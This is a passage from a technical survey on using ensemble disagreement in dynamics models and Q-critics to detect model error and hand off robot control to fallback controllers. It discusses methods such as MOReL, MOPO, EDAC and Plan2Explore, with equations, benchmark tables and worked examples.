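Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected discounted return in the real environment and $J_p(\pi)$ is the return in the pessimistic model. $R$ is the largest possible size of a reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $D_0$ is the error in the learned distribution of starting states, and $\alpha$ is the largest error the model may make on a known pair. Both errors are total variation distances, which are 0 when two probability distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

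The theorem also limits how unfair the pessimism can be:

$$J_p(\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi) - \frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\,D_0 - \frac{2\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha - \frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\gamma^{T}\right].$$

$T$ is the hitting time, the number of steps before the policy first reaches an unknown pair in the real environment. With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of the last term is $2/0.01 = 200$, the gap between the best possible return (100) and the worst (−100). If the policy first reaches an unknown pair at step 100, the term is $200 \times 0.99^{100}$, or about 73. At step 500 it is only about 1.3, which hardly matters. A good policy that reaches an unknown pair early can therefore look bad in the pessimistic model, and training may pass it over.

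With the same numbers, the term containing $\alpha$ becomes $19{,}800\,\alpha$, so the guarantee is useful only if the model is very accurate. A model error of 0.01 gives an allowance of 198, almost the entire range of possible returns, which makes the floor almost uninformative. At 0.001 the allowance is about 20. These are worst-case figures, and the actual gap can be much smaller.

The theorem assumes a detector that labels a pair known only if the model's error there is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$. Disagreement cannot provide that guarantee, because all four members may make the same mistake. The proof therefore does not cover the implementation used in the experiments, though it supports the design. In those experiments, the return in the pessimistic model closely followed the true return on four simulated robots and never greatly exceeded it.

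Pessimism also limits what a policy can learn from poor data. MOReL's return on Hopper was 2,354 with data from an untrained random policy and 3,642 with data from a partially trained one. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the returns were 1,001 and 3,663. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no offline method can match the best policy when the dataset leaves out states and actions that policy needs.

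### MOPO's soft penalty

MOPO does not end the rollout. Instead it subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that error counts. Yu and colleagues show that if $u$ is never smaller than the true error, and $\lambda$ is large enough, the penalised return is a lower bound on the real one, much as in MOReL.

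The soft penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps when the reward justifies them. For example, a plan that crosses three uncertain states, each with a penalty of 2, and then earns 1 point per step for 50 steps still gains 44 points, ignoring discounting. MOReL would end the rollout at the first uncertain state if the disagreement there exceeded its threshold, so the plan would never earn the 50 points.

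This flexibility helped when the task differed from the one in the data. Yu and colleagues trained on recordings of HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, but rewarded it for jumping instead. The best recorded run scored 1,809 under the new reward, while MOPO's policy averaged 4,017. The same kind of training without the penalty averaged 2,971 and varied widely between training runs. In a second test, where Ant had to run at an angle of 30°, MOPO scored 2,531 and the unpenalised method scored 14.

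MOPO trains an ensemble but bases its penalty on predicted noise rather than disagreement. Each member predicts a mean next state and the noise around it, and $u$ is the largest noise that any member predicts. The penalty would therefore be much larger if all the members predicted the same position with a noise of 10 cm than if they predicted positions a metre apart, each with a noise of 1 mm. Yu and colleagues wanted a measure that captured both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. They acknowledge that theirs has no theoretical guarantee but say that it was accurate enough in practice.

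*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the uncertainty in MOPO-style methods as typically epistemic and estimated from ensemble disagreement. This description does not match MOPO's own formula, though it may fit later variants better. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO to another training algorithm and penalises imagined steps with high epistemic uncertainty. A builder who wants a disagreement penalty should check which formula the code uses. In all of these methods, the penalty affects the policy during training and is not used to hand off control on the robot.

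### Which signals track the model's real errors

A gate that watches a dynamics model needs a signal that rises when the model is wrong. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six candidates on the same ensembles:

- the largest predicted noise, as in MOPO
- the largest distance between two members' predictions, as in MOReL
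- the ensemble variance, which is the combined variance $\sigma_*^2$ from deep ensembles, predicted noise included
- the ensemble standard deviation, which is the square root of that variance
- the log-likelihood variance, which measures how much the members differ in the probability they give to one sampled next state
- the leave-one-out divergence, which measures how far one member's predicted distribution lies from that of the others combined.

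They tested the signals in two ways. In the transfer test, they trained the models on one dataset and measured their errors on datasets that different policies had collected from the same simulated robot. For the second test, on exploited rollouts, they trained policies in the model without any penalty and kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They then fed each imagined state and action from these policies' rollouts into the simulator and compared the true next state with the predicted one.

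The table shows the rank correlation between each signal and the model's squared error. A value of 1 means the signal ranks all the predictions correctly from most to least accurate, and 0 means it gives no information about their order.

| Signal | Transfer, HalfCheetah | Transfer, Hopper | Exploited, HalfCheetah | Exploited, Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
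| Largest distance (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation did best or tied for best in every column, but the top four signals were close. MOPO's noise signal did surprisingly well even though it ignores disagreement. This may be because these simulators have no randomness, so any noise a member predicts comes from its own poor fit. A real robot also faces randomness, such as slipping wheels, and a signal that includes it could trigger handoffs that more data would not prevent.

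All four of the better signals did worse on HalfCheetah when the policy had exploited the model. Rollouts from such policies are the harder and more relevant test, and the signals could do even worse when the policy is trained with a penalty. These policies trained without one, so nothing steered them towards errors that the signals miss. Training with a penalty favours those errors because they go unpenalised.

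#### Model error is not distance from the data

Along a single rollout, the model's errors came in spikes rather than growing smoothly, and the predictions often recovered afterwards. Lu and colleagues therefore also treated each signal as an alarm for the worst 10%, 5% or 1% of steps. They defined the worst steps in two ways, by the model's error and by the distance from the nearest recorded state and action.

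Each alarm's score was its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen bad step has a higher signal than a randomly chosen ordinary one. For the worst 10% of steps, the ensemble standard deviation scored 0.90 on model error but 0.79 on distance. For the worst 1%, it scored 0.93 and 0.90, respectively. MOReL's signal showed a similar gap.

A model's prediction error does not always increase with distance from its training data. In one Hopper rollout, the model made a large error in a state close to its training data and later predicted accurately in states far from it. Disagreement follows the error, which is useful for a gate that should stop the robot when predictions fail. Checking whether the robot has left the training data requires a different detector.

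A detector with a high AUC can also raise many false alarms when bad steps are rare. For the worst 1% of steps, the ensemble standard deviation had an average precision of 0.25, so about one alarm in four was correct, averaged over the range of thresholds, compared with one in a hundred for random alarms. But if each flagged step led to a handoff, an operator would still see about three false alarms for every correct one.

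#### How many members

MOPO's noise signal and MOReL's distance both take a maximum over the ensemble members, and both shifted with ensemble size in these tests. The ensemble standard deviation and variance changed much less.

More members did not always make a signal more accurate, and the best number depended on the robot, the data and the signal. A method can also use different members to predict the next state and to estimate uncertainty. MOPO generates each next state with its five most accurate members but computes the penalty from all seven, while MOReL uses four for both. Lu and colleagues ran an automatic search for the best settings in twelve combinations of robot and dataset. The search chose between 6 and 13 members and mostly picked the ensemble standard deviation or variance as the signal. The tuned version averaged 65.2 points, on a scale where 100 matches an expert, against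 34.2 for MOPO with its original settings. But such a search has to score every candidate policy, and Lu and colleagues say that methods for doing so without access to the environment are still developing.

#### Differences between MOReL's paper and its code

MOReL's benchmark scores are weaker evidence for the halt than they seem, because the published code differs from the paper. Lu and colleagues found that the code has no HALT state, calculates the threshold differently and uses a very different penalty. It also has a larger policy network and sets a minimum rollout length of four steps, which the paper does not mention.

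Ending a rollout early can have the same effect as an endless HALT state if the single penalty is large enough, so the lack of a HALT state may not matter by itself. Across twelve standard tests, MOReL averaged 64.4 points and MOPO 36.6, but MOReL used a newer version of the data with better recordings for Hopper. Lu and colleagues could not tell whether MOReL did better because of its halt or because of its training algorithm and model design.

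### Stopping a robot while it runs

A gate on a running robot can measure how much the ensemble members disagree about the result of each proposed action. It also needs a fallback controller, and it must hand off control while that controller can still reach safety. A gate that checks only the next step may hand off too late.

Seo and colleagues used a simulated car that moves at 1 metre per second, cannot brake and turns at most 1.25 radians per second, so its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 metres. If it drives straight at a wall, it must start turning at least 0.8 metres away, but it covers only 5 centimetres in one time step of 0.05 seconds. If disagreement rises only at the wall, a gate that looks one step ahead will trigger about 15 steps too late.

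Seo and colleagues solve this by calculating, for each state, whether the robot can still avoid trouble if it does its best from then on. Their system learns from camera images. A world model, which is a dynamics model that first compresses the images into a short list of numbers $z$, predicts how $z$ changes with each action. A separate ensemble, with ten members for the car and five for a robot arm, predicts the next $z$ as well, and its disagreement gives the uncertainty $u$. They then define a safety margin

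$$\ell'(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\; c\,(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\ell(z)$ is a learned score that is negative in states the data label as failures, $\epsilon$ is the disagreement threshold and $c$ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the state is a known failure or if the disagreement on the way there was too high. They set $\epsilon$ with conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out recordings to limit false alarms on familiar data.

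The safety value $V$ of a state is the smallest margin the robot will meet from there on, assuming that it always picks the safest action. Leaving out the discounting that training requires,

$$V(\tilde z) = \min\{\ell'(\tilde z),\; \max_a V(\tilde z')\},$$

where $\tilde z$ stands for $z$ and $u$ together and $\tilde z'$ is the predicted result of action $a$. If $V$ is negative, the robot can no longer avoid either a failure or unknown territory. Reinforcement learning estimates $V$ in imagined rollouts and also trains a fallback policy that chooses the safest action. While the robot runs, the gate predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to. If its value is above a small margin, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

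MOReL and this filter both treat high disagreement as failure in imagined rollouts, but Seo and colleagues also keep the ensemble and the value function on the robot and use them to check every action. Computing the prediction and its uncertainty takes less than 0.1 seconds on a desktop computer.

#### Disagreement measured against noise

Seo and colleagues measure disagreement with the Jensen–Rényi divergence instead of the variance of the members' predictions. It compares the spread of the members' combined predicted distribution with the average spread of their individual distributions. If two members predict mean positions 1 cm apart and the predicted noise is 1 mm for each, the divergence is about 0.69, the highest possible value for two members. If the predicted noise is 5 cm for each, the divergence is about 0.005, because the distributions overlap almost completely. The variance of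 the two means is the same in both cases.

They tested the alternatives on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, leaving the top block on the bottom one. The table shows results from 1,000 random starting positions. The last column shows how often the filter overrode the original policy, and the other results are shares of runs.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Timeout | Overridden |
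|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Known failures only | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 7.2% |
| Unfamiliar states only | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 13.5% |
| Both, variance of the means | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 50.9% |
| Both, largest predicted noise | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 38.7% |
| Both, Jensen–Rényi divergence | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 37.7% |

Adding disagreement to a filter that had covered only known failures cut the failure rate from 30% to 20%. A version trained only on successful runs, which treated only unfamiliar states as failures, did worse than the full version, so labelled failures still helped.

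Seo and colleagues report that the Jensen–Rényi version had the lowest failure rate, but in their results the variance version failed slightly less often, in 18% of runs against 20%. With 1,000 starting positions each, that difference could be chance. The difference in timeouts is clear. The variance version ran out of time in 28% of runs and overrode the policy about half the time, which suggests that it intervened in response to ordinary noise. If every handoff went to a person instead of a fallback policy, even the Jensen–Rényi version's 37.7% override rate would far exceed most intervention budgets.

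In the car test, the filter's accuracy depended heavily on the threshold. At the calibrated value, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states and let the car continue in 93% of safe ones. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, the filter recognised only 43% of unsafe states. When they lowered it by 0.3 instead, the filter let the car continue in 85% of safe states.

They also tested the filter on a real robot arm playing Jenga, with 720 recorded runs as training data, 90 of which ended in failure. A person controlled the arm, and the filter stepped in when an action risked toppling the tower. They then replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had knocked the tower over. The tower fell less often with this filter than with the one that covered only known failures. Because all 50 sequences had originally toppled the tower, the replay could not measure false alarms.

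The filter's statistical guarantee covers only how often it mistakes familiar states for unfamiliar ones. It does not rule out failure, because the model can still be wrong in familiar states. Seo and colleagues also assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it or its camera images. If something does, the fallback policy has to act in a situation it did not train for, using predictions from a model that has just become unreliable. Seo and colleagues recommend a separate monitor to detect such disturbances. A fallback controller that does not depend on the learned model, such as one that brakes or holds still, would then be safer, provided that stopping is safe.

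## Disagreement about the value of an action

Ensemble members can also estimate how well an action will turn out, which is more relevant to deciding when to hand off control. Two very different grasps can both succeed, while one of two nearly identical steering commands can send a car off a cliff. Q-functions, often called critics, estimate an action's expected future reward. They are harder to learn than models that predict actions or next states, because a recording includes the next state but only the future reward earned by whoever was in control at the time.

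### Learning a value from later values

Q-learning fills this gap with the network's own estimates. Suppose a robot in state $s$ takes action $a$, receives reward $r$ and reaches state $s'$. Training then moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-).$$

$\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the network's weights, which training refreshes only occasionally so that the target stays fixed between refreshes. With a reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a best estimate of 20 in the next state, the target is 20.8. Over many updates, the estimates for earlier actions come to reflect the later rewards they led to.

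Errors spread backward in the same way. Suppose the best recorded action in $s'$ is worth 20, and the network rates an action that nobody ever tried there at 30, although its true value is 5. The maximum is then 30, so the target becomes 30.7, and the network learns a wrong value for $a$, even though $a$ is in the data. The error then spreads to the state before $s$. At a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 10 is still about 6 after spreading back fifty steps. As with a learned dynamics model, further practice would correct the error, but offline reinforcement learning allows none.

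The damage can be severe. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) reports results on 18 datasets from three simulated robots, using a scale where 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. SAC (soft actor-critic), a standard algorithm with two critics, averaged 16.2, while behavioural cloning averaged 49.9. On recordings of an expert controlling the one-legged Hopper, SAC scored 0.7 and cloning scored 107.7.

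### Bootstrapped DQN

The gates described below use ensembles adapted from work on exploration. DQN (deep Q-network) is Q-learning with a neural network, and it became famous for playing Atari games. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), Osband, Blundell and colleagues split the network into ten output branches, or heads, after the layers that process the image. Each head estimates the value of every action and learns from an older copy of itself. The agent picks one head at random at the start of each game and follows it until the game ends, so it tries one consistent strategy at a time. Across 49 Atari games, this method reached human performance about 30% faster on average than DQN, and the program ran only about 20% slower.

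Osband and colleagues planned to give each head its own random share of the data, but the size of the share made little difference, so they trained every head on all of it. They suggest that the heads still differed because each started from different random weights and learned from its own targets, which could magnify small initial differences. The shared layers save computation but make the heads more alike, which is a drawback for a gate that relies on their disagreement.

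### Three rules for caution

Suppose five critics rate two actions as follows. The spread is the standard deviation of the five estimates.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 9.25, 9.75, 10, 10.25, 10.75 | 5, 9, 11, 13, 17 |
| Mean | 10 | 11 |
| Spread | 0.5 | 4 |
| Minimum | 9.25 | 5 |
| Mean less 1 × spread | 9.5 | 7 |
| Mean less 2 × spread | 9 | 3 |
| Spread divided by mean | 0.05 | 0.36 |

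A robot that maximises the mean picks B. It picks A if it maximises the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the spread, provided the multiple is above about 0.29. A program can use either of these cautious values to rank actions or to check an action against a floor. It can use the ratio only to accept or reject an action, and with a cut-off of 0.2 it accepts A and rejects B.

The minimum and the penalised mean are closely related. If the estimates follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, An and colleagues show that the expected minimum over $N$ critics is roughly

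$$m - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N - \pi/8}{N - \pi/4 + 1}\right)\sigma,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The penalty is about 0.6 standard deviations with two critics, 1.6 with ten and 3.0 with 500. For action B, the expected minimum drops from 8.6 to 4.8 to −1.1. Adding critics is therefore an expensive way to become more cautious, and it silently changes how often a fixed floor triggers. With the penalised mean, the builder sets the strength of the penalty directly.

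The ratio is a poor measure of disagreement when the mean is near zero or negative. An action with a mean of 0.1 and a spread of 0.5 has a ratio of 5, a hundred times that of action A, although the critics disagree by the same amount. The ratio is undefined when the mean is zero. A negative mean gives a negative ratio, which is below any positive cut-off, so the action passes however much the critics disagree.

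The ratio also depends on the reward's zero point. Adding 1 to the reward at every step of an endless task does not change which policy is best, but with a discount factor of 0.99 it adds 100 to every value. Action B's ratio then falls from 0.36 to 0.036, so B passes a cut-off of 0.2. A cut-off on the spread itself avoids these problems, but it has to change whenever someone rescales the reward.

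### Pessimism from many critics

An and colleagues applied the minimum to offline learning with SAC-N, which is SAC with $N$ critics instead of two. The critics' lowest estimate sets the training target, and the policy learns to maximise the lowest estimate. This reduces the value of actions that the critics rate very differently, but an unrecorded action keeps most of its value if the critics agree on it. The resulting policies chose actions further from the recorded ones than policies trained with conservative Q-learning (CQL), the previous leading method, which lowers the values of unfamiliar actions whether or not the critics agree.

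SAC-N sometimes needed hundreds of critics, including 500 on one Hopper dataset. An and colleagues traced this to the critics' gradients, which measure how each estimate changes with the action. Suppose five critics all give a recorded action a value of 10. If their estimates rise by 1.9, 2, 2, 2 and 2.1 per unit in some direction, then half a unit away the mean is 11 and the spread is only 0.03. That action looks better than the recorded one and incurs almost no penalty, though no data support it. If the slopes are instead −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the mean stays at 10 and the spread is 0.7.

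Their second method, EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic), therefore adds a training term that pushes the critics' gradients at recorded actions to point in different directions. It needed fewer than 50 critics on the Hopper datasets. The table gives average scores over the 18 datasets and computing requirements on one Hopper dataset, where SAC-N used 500 critics.

| Method | Average score | Seconds per 1,000 updates | GPU memory (GB) |
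|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 16.2 | 21.4 | 1.3 |
| CQL | 73.7 | 38.2 | 1.4 |
| SAC-N | 84.5 | 44.1 | 5.1 |
| EDAC | 85.2 | 30.8 | 1.8 |

Diversity helped most when data were scarce. With 25 human demonstrations of a simulated robot hand turning a pen, about 5,000 steps in total, SAC-N scored 9.5, behavior cloning 25.8 and EDAC 52.1. But on two other tasks for the same hand, hammering and moving a ball, no method scored above 6.

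This use of disagreement shapes the policy during training and does not hand off control. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) doesn't either. It scores a planned sequence of actions by their Q-values and subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's variance. The planner avoids uncertain sequences but always returns some plan, so stopping the robot requires another rule for when even the best plan is too uncertain. In EDAC, every critic also trains towards the same target, so an error in that target affects all of them.

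### Checking that the robot can get back

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) used a Q-ensemble as a gate. The aim was for robots to practise a task without a person putting everything back after each attempt. The agent learns a forward policy, which attempts the task, and a reset policy, which returns the robot and the objects to their starting positions. The reset policy has its own critics. If the only reward is 1 for a successful reset, the critics' estimates are roughly the chance that a reset will succeed.

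1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. Every critic estimates how well the reset policy would do after that action.
3. If the combined estimate is below a threshold, $Q_{\min}$, the gate cancels the action and the reset policy takes over.
4. If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, a person resets the scene.

The gate can use the maximum, mean or minimum of the estimates. By default, Eysenbach and colleagues used the minimum from 20 critics and a threshold of 10, on a scale from 0 to 100. The robot therefore stops if any estimate is below 10. Estimates of 15, 50 and 95 don't stop it, even though they disagree widely, because none is below the threshold.

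In a simulated task where an arm pushes a puck, the agent needed half as many manual resets as one that was manually reset after every attempt, and it eventually earned the same reward. In another task, a simulated runner practised on a 14-metre cliff. It needed about a tenth as many manual resets and ended with a higher reward, because it spent less time stuck at the bottom. Raising $Q_{\min}$ to 80 in the pushing task cut manual resets by 33% and barely lowered the reward.

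With a single critic instead of an ensemble, the agent failed to learn the pushing task and still needed many manual resets. The rule for combining the critics mattered less. The minimum, mean and maximum gave similar results in the continuous tasks. In a small grid world, however, the minimum and the mean stopped the agent so often at high thresholds that it never solved the task, while the maximum let it explore. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that much of the ensemble's benefit comes from less biased estimates in unfamiliar states, so their results are stronger evidence for using several critics than for taking the minimum.

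The critics here estimate how well the fallback controller would do if it took over, which is what matters for a handoff. A low value means that it will soon be too late to hand off, whereas a low value under the task policy would mean that the task is going badly. But the critics have to learn from experience which states are dangerous. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that the agent cannot avoid a dangerous state until it has ended up in that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset.

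### Driving agents that fall back to braking

A gate can also use the spread of the critics' estimates directly. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, trained ten critics to drive a simulated 16-metre truck on a three-lane motorway. Critic $k$ adds the outputs of two networks, $Q_k = f_k + \beta p_k$, where the constant $\beta$ scales the second. Training changes only $f_k$, so $p_k$ keeps its random starting weights. In situations that come up often, $f_k$ learns to cancel out $\beta p_k$. Elsewhere $\beta p_k$ still affects the estimates, which diverge because $p_k$ is different for each critic. Each critic is also trained on only about half of the experience.

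The truck chooses the action with the highest mean value among those whose ratio of spread to mean is below a cut-off. If no action passes, it stays in its lane and brakes hard. After training, the ratio for chosen actions in ordinary traffic was about 0.01, so Hoel and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.02. This cut-off would reject both actions in the example with five critics.

They then created two situations that never occurred in training. In the first, a car had stopped 300 metres ahead and slower traffic blocked the next lane. The critics' mean was still highest for keeping speed, which would have caused a crash. But the ratio passed the cut-off as soon as the stopped car came within the truck's 200-metre sensor range, and the truck braked in time. An ordinary DQN agent braked too late. In the second, a car came up from behind in the next lane at 55 metres per second. Changing lanes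 had a ratio above 0.025, while staying in the lane and braking gently had about 0.015. The truck braked gently, let the car pass and then changed lanes, without using the fallback. These are single demonstrations, and the second depended on a narrow margin around the cut-off.

Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, applied the same method to a car crossing a junction. The ratio for chosen actions averaged 0.04, with a 99th percentile of 0.15, so they chose a cut-off of 0.2, ten times the motorway cut-off. The rewards probably explain part of the difference. The truck received a reward at every step, which keeps values well above zero, whereas the car received 1 for reaching its goal and −1 for a collision, so its values could be near or below zero, where the ratio is least reliable.

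The gate prevented every collision in 100 test episodes like those in training, though the true collision rate with the gate could still be as high as about 3%. Some of the collisions without the gate happened in rare situations, where the critics still disagreed because training had seldom updated them. The gate also prevented most collisions when the other cars drove at up to 20 metres per second, compared with at most 12 in training.

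### Separating unlucky outcomes from missing knowledge

In *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021), Hoel, Wolff and Laine replaced the ratio with a cut-off on variance, without explaining the change. They also had each of ten critics estimate the distribution of an action's possible returns, not only the mean. The variance of the possible returns, averaged over the critics, estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance between the critics' mean returns estimates epistemic uncertainty.

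The test scenario was a junction with dense traffic and a partly blocked view. If either measure exceeded its limit, a fallback stopped the truck before the junction. The limits are standard deviations of the return. When the truck was too close to stop in time, the learned policy kept control, because stopping in the middle of the junction would cause more crashes. The table averages results from five trained agents, each of which drove 1,000 episodes.

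| Limit on possible returns | Limit on disagreement between critics | Collisions | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| 2.0 | None | 0.5% | 38.4 s |
| 1.5 | None | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| 1.0 | None | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Tightening the limit on possible returns removed all collisions but more than doubled the crossing time. Adding a limit on disagreement removed the last few collisions and added less than two seconds to the crossing time, although those collisions had occurred in only about three of every 1,000 episodes. When crossing cars drove faster than any in training, a strict limit on disagreement kept collisions near zero, but more episodes ran out of time because the truck did not cross.

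In familiar traffic, the number of critics and the size of the random part $\beta$ had little effect on how well an agent drove. They did affect how well the critics' disagreement identified unfamiliar traffic, so a builder who checks only the driving score can overlook poor detection.

### Low value and uncertain value

Suppose five critics estimate the chance that a robot will finish its task. In one state they give 0.08, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.12, and in another 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. The means are 0.10 and 0.50, and the standard deviations are about 0.01 and 0.28, but the minimums are nearly the same, so a gate that uses only the minimum treats the two states alike.

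In the first state, the critics agree that the policy will probably fail. More data would be unlikely to change that, so the robot should choose a different action or hand off while the fallback controller can still help. In the second state, the policy may be able to finish. A person might quickly see that it can, or the robot might slow down and look again, and the recording would be worth adding to the training data. A builder can distinguish the two cases by setting separate thresholds for the mean and the spread.

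A test of spread alone can also fail in the opposite way, by allowing an action that the critics agree is bad. Suppose every action but one fails the test in Hoel and colleagues' driving rule, and the critics agree that the remaining one leads to a crash. The car takes that action instead of braking. ThriftyDAgger has a separate test for low value, but it relies on a single Q-function, so the gate has no measure of how reliable the value estimate is.

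The gates that Eysenbach and Hoel and their colleagues built ran only in simulation. Recent systems for physical robots also put critics in the gate, but they use signals other than disagreement between several critics. *SEVI* (2026) has an evidential critic, a network that estimates both the risk of an action and how well the data support that estimate. A recovery policy takes over if the risk is too high or the support too weak. Only the gate uses the uncertainty. The recovery policy learns from predicted risk and demonstrated corrections, not by trial and error on the robot, which could cause damage close to failure. In *UniIntervene* (2026), a critic tests for low value by watching for a lasting lack of progress, and the system then replaces the robot's action with a corrective one. There is little evidence yet of how well a Q-ensemble would time handoffs on a real robot.

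### What critics catch and what they inherit

Critics estimate the value of an action's consequences, so they can give similar values to actions that differ in ways that do not matter. When an ensemble of policies splits between two good routes, critics that have learned both routes give both a high value. Critics can also signal danger when the policies agree. Suppose every policy proposes the same small movement near the edge of a table because every demonstration included it. If the object fell to the floor in some of the critics' training runs, their estimates for that movement can be low or differ sharply.

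*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) compares EnsembleDAgger's rule with a person supervising the same agent to show the weakness of action variance. At one step, the variance stayed below the threshold just before a safety violation. At another, it triggered a request for help while the agent was behaving correctly. The paper's method uses a learned Q-value as its gate instead. The paper uses these two steps to argue for replacing the older rule, so they show that such errors happen but not how often.

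However, critics' estimates reflect only what the reward measures. The reward for the car at the junction penalized jerky movement, but the reward for the truck in the 2021 test did not. The truck's critics could therefore agree closely on the value of a crossing that would throw a passenger forward. Eysenbach and colleagues count every manual reset as equally bad, so their critics' estimates do not reflect that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. Adding critics or making them more diverse would not expose either problem, because every critic learns from the same reward.

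## Using disagreement to explore and using it to stop

Offline methods such as MOReL make a policy avoid states where the ensemble members disagree, but other methods reward an agent for going there. In simple form, both score an option as

$$\text{score} = r + w\,u,$$

where $r$ is the expected reward, $u$ is the disagreement and $w$ is a weight. The weight is positive for exploration and negative for caution. The table applies both signs to two invented options.

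| Option | Reward | Disagreement | Score, $w = +1$ | Score, $w = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 | −0.1 |

A weight of +1 picks B and a weight of −1 picks A. The choice flips at a weight of about 0.29.

Trying B can be worthwhile if the robot learns from the result. Suppose B's true reward is 1.5 with a probability of 30% and 0.5 otherwise, which averages 0.8. Trying B once lowers the expected reward by 0.2. If the robot then faces the same choice ten more times, it gains 0.5 each time if B turns out to be better, for an average gain of 1.5. A robot whose policy no longer changes loses the 0.2 on average and gains nothing later. And if B's bad outcome breaks the gripper, the robot can't make the ten later choices.

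### Why noise stops attracting the agent

In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) trained five dynamics models and used the variance of their predictions as the agent's only reward. As the models train on the agent's experience, the variance falls in places the agent has visited, so it moves on to others.

Earlier methods rewarded the agent for prediction error, the gap between the predicted next state and the real one. This works badly when outcomes are random. Suppose an agent can flip a fair coin that gives −1 or 1. A model trained on squared error learns to predict 0, so its squared error is 1 on every flip. The reward never fades, and the agent can go on flipping the coin forever.

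An ensemble's members also all learn to predict 0, so their disagreement shrinks. If each member averages its own bootstrapped sample of the flips, the variance between them is about 0.1 after 10 flips and 0.01 after 100. The agent is drawn to the coin at first, but less so as the flips accumulate. With more complicated noise, the disagreement may take far longer to shrink.

The same property is a weakness in a gate. Once the members have learned that an action has two equally likely outcomes, they disagree very little, even if one of those outcomes is a collision. A gate that must catch such risks also needs an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty or of the chance of failure.

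Pathak and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. A 0 always led to another 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward based on prediction error stayed high for the 1s, but disagreement fell to almost nothing for both. In a simulated maze, agents trained with the two rewards did about equally well. When the researchers added a television that showed random images when the agent changed the channel, the agent rewarded for disagreement did better.

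They then trained a real robot arm with three objects in front of it and disagreement as its only reward. After 700 interactions, the arm touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its moves, compared with 17% for random moves and 1% for a policy trained on prediction error. Much of the gap between the two trained policies may come from how they learned. Because disagreement depends only on the models' outputs, a program can calculate how to change an action to increase it. Prediction error also depends on what actually happens, so that policy had to learn by trial and error, which was about ten times slower in simulation.

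A gate relies on the same feature of disagreement. It can compute the number before the robot moves, whereas prediction error arrives only afterwards.

### Planning towards disagreement

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduced Plan2Explore, an agent that learns a world model from camera images. Five small networks predict the compressed form of the next image, and a policy trains in imagined rollouts to reach states where the five disagree. The agent then carries out that policy and adds the recording to its data. Once exploration ends, a new policy trains in the same world model, using the task reward instead of disagreement.

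They justify the bonus as an estimate of information gain. Write $h$ for the compressed next image and $\theta$ for the unknown parameters of the true dynamics. What the agent can expect to learn from action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$I(h;\theta \mid s,a) = H(h \mid s,a) - H(h \mid \theta,s,a),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the total uncertainty about the next image. The last is the part that would remain if the agent knew the dynamics, which is noise. Every member assumes the same fixed amount of noise, so the last term is constant, and the agent learns most where the members' predictions lie farthest apart.

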